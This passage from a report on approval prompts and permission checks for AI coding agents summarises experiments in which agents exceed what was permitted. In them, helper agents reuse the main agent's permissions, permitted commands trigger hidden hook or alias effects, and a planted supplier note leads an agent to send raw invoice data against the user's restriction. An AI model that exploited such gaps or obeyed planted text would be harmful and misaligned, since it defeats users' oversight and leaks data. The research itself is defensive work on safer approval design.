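In one test, a rule allowed the agent to run one exact command that saves changes to a software project. The project had a hook, a small script that runs automatically before each save, and this one added every changed file to the save. The project also contained an unfinished edit to a file of notes. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the agent ran the permitted command and the hook included the notes. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

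The other runs show another problem with approving exact text. In ten of them, the agent tried to save only the file it had been working on. This was safer than the broader command that had been permitted, but Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match.

Wang planted the hook and the notes, so 45% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real projects. The permission also came from a rule written in advance, not from a person answering a dialog. But programmers do use such hooks, and a person who approved the same text in a dialog would have had no better warning.

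He then added a token that tied each approval to details such as the agent's identity, the session, the tool and the permitted command. The token stopped helper agents from using a permission meant for the main agent, which they had done in 18 of 19 runs. But the hook still saved the notes in 8 of 20 runs, compared with 9 before. In those runs the command was exactly what the rule permitted, so the token didn't block it. ASU would presumably fail here too, since it would run the stored command and the hook along with it.

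A related test shows that the model's own caution may come too late. A rule permitted a command that normally just displays a file, but on this machine the command's name ran a different program, which also changed another file. The change happened in all 20 runs. In one run, the model declined to write anything because it decided it shouldn't use its read permission to write, but the command it had considered safe had already changed the file.

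Trusted code can handle some of these effects by working out the result before it asks for approval. For a save, it could run the hook first, list the files the save would include, and bind the approval to that list. The company could run other commands where they can't reach anything outside the task. A database restart is harder because nobody can rehearse it on the live system, and the engineer has to know what else depends on the database.

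### Harm that builds up over several steps

Even if a card is accurate and the action has no hidden effects, the action may be the last step in something the user has forbidden. The policy check can catch simple cases by keeping a total, although data is harder to add up than money. When Kodathala and colleagues split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval, the attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

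*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the file and the recipient all look right. An approval card generated from the tool call would be accurate, but the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

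The researchers designed an approval screen that supplies this history. Trusted code records each step and tracks which data went into which file, much as taint labels do. The screen shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact action, and a one-sentence summary of the combined effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that summary, but the screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction.

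Of the four studies, only the one by Hossain and colleagues tested people. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen. Every participant judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
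| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With the restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Participants with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, and most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. The benefit of arranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the group that saw arranged facts had an approval rate about eight percentage points lower than the group that saw them unarranged, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

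Language models achieved 98% with trusted cards, but people in the human study who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the human study depended on earlier steps that the arguments don't show. But even with the best screen, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had nothing else to do and half of all requests were unsafe. An engineer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may be less alert.

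Hossain and colleagues also let the trusted code itself refuse an action when it detected a violation or lacked the records to check the action. With one small open model as the agent, this cut the share of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. When some records were missing, it completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the code refused any action it couldn't check. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. The engineer would then get fewer requests, mainly those that need his judgement.
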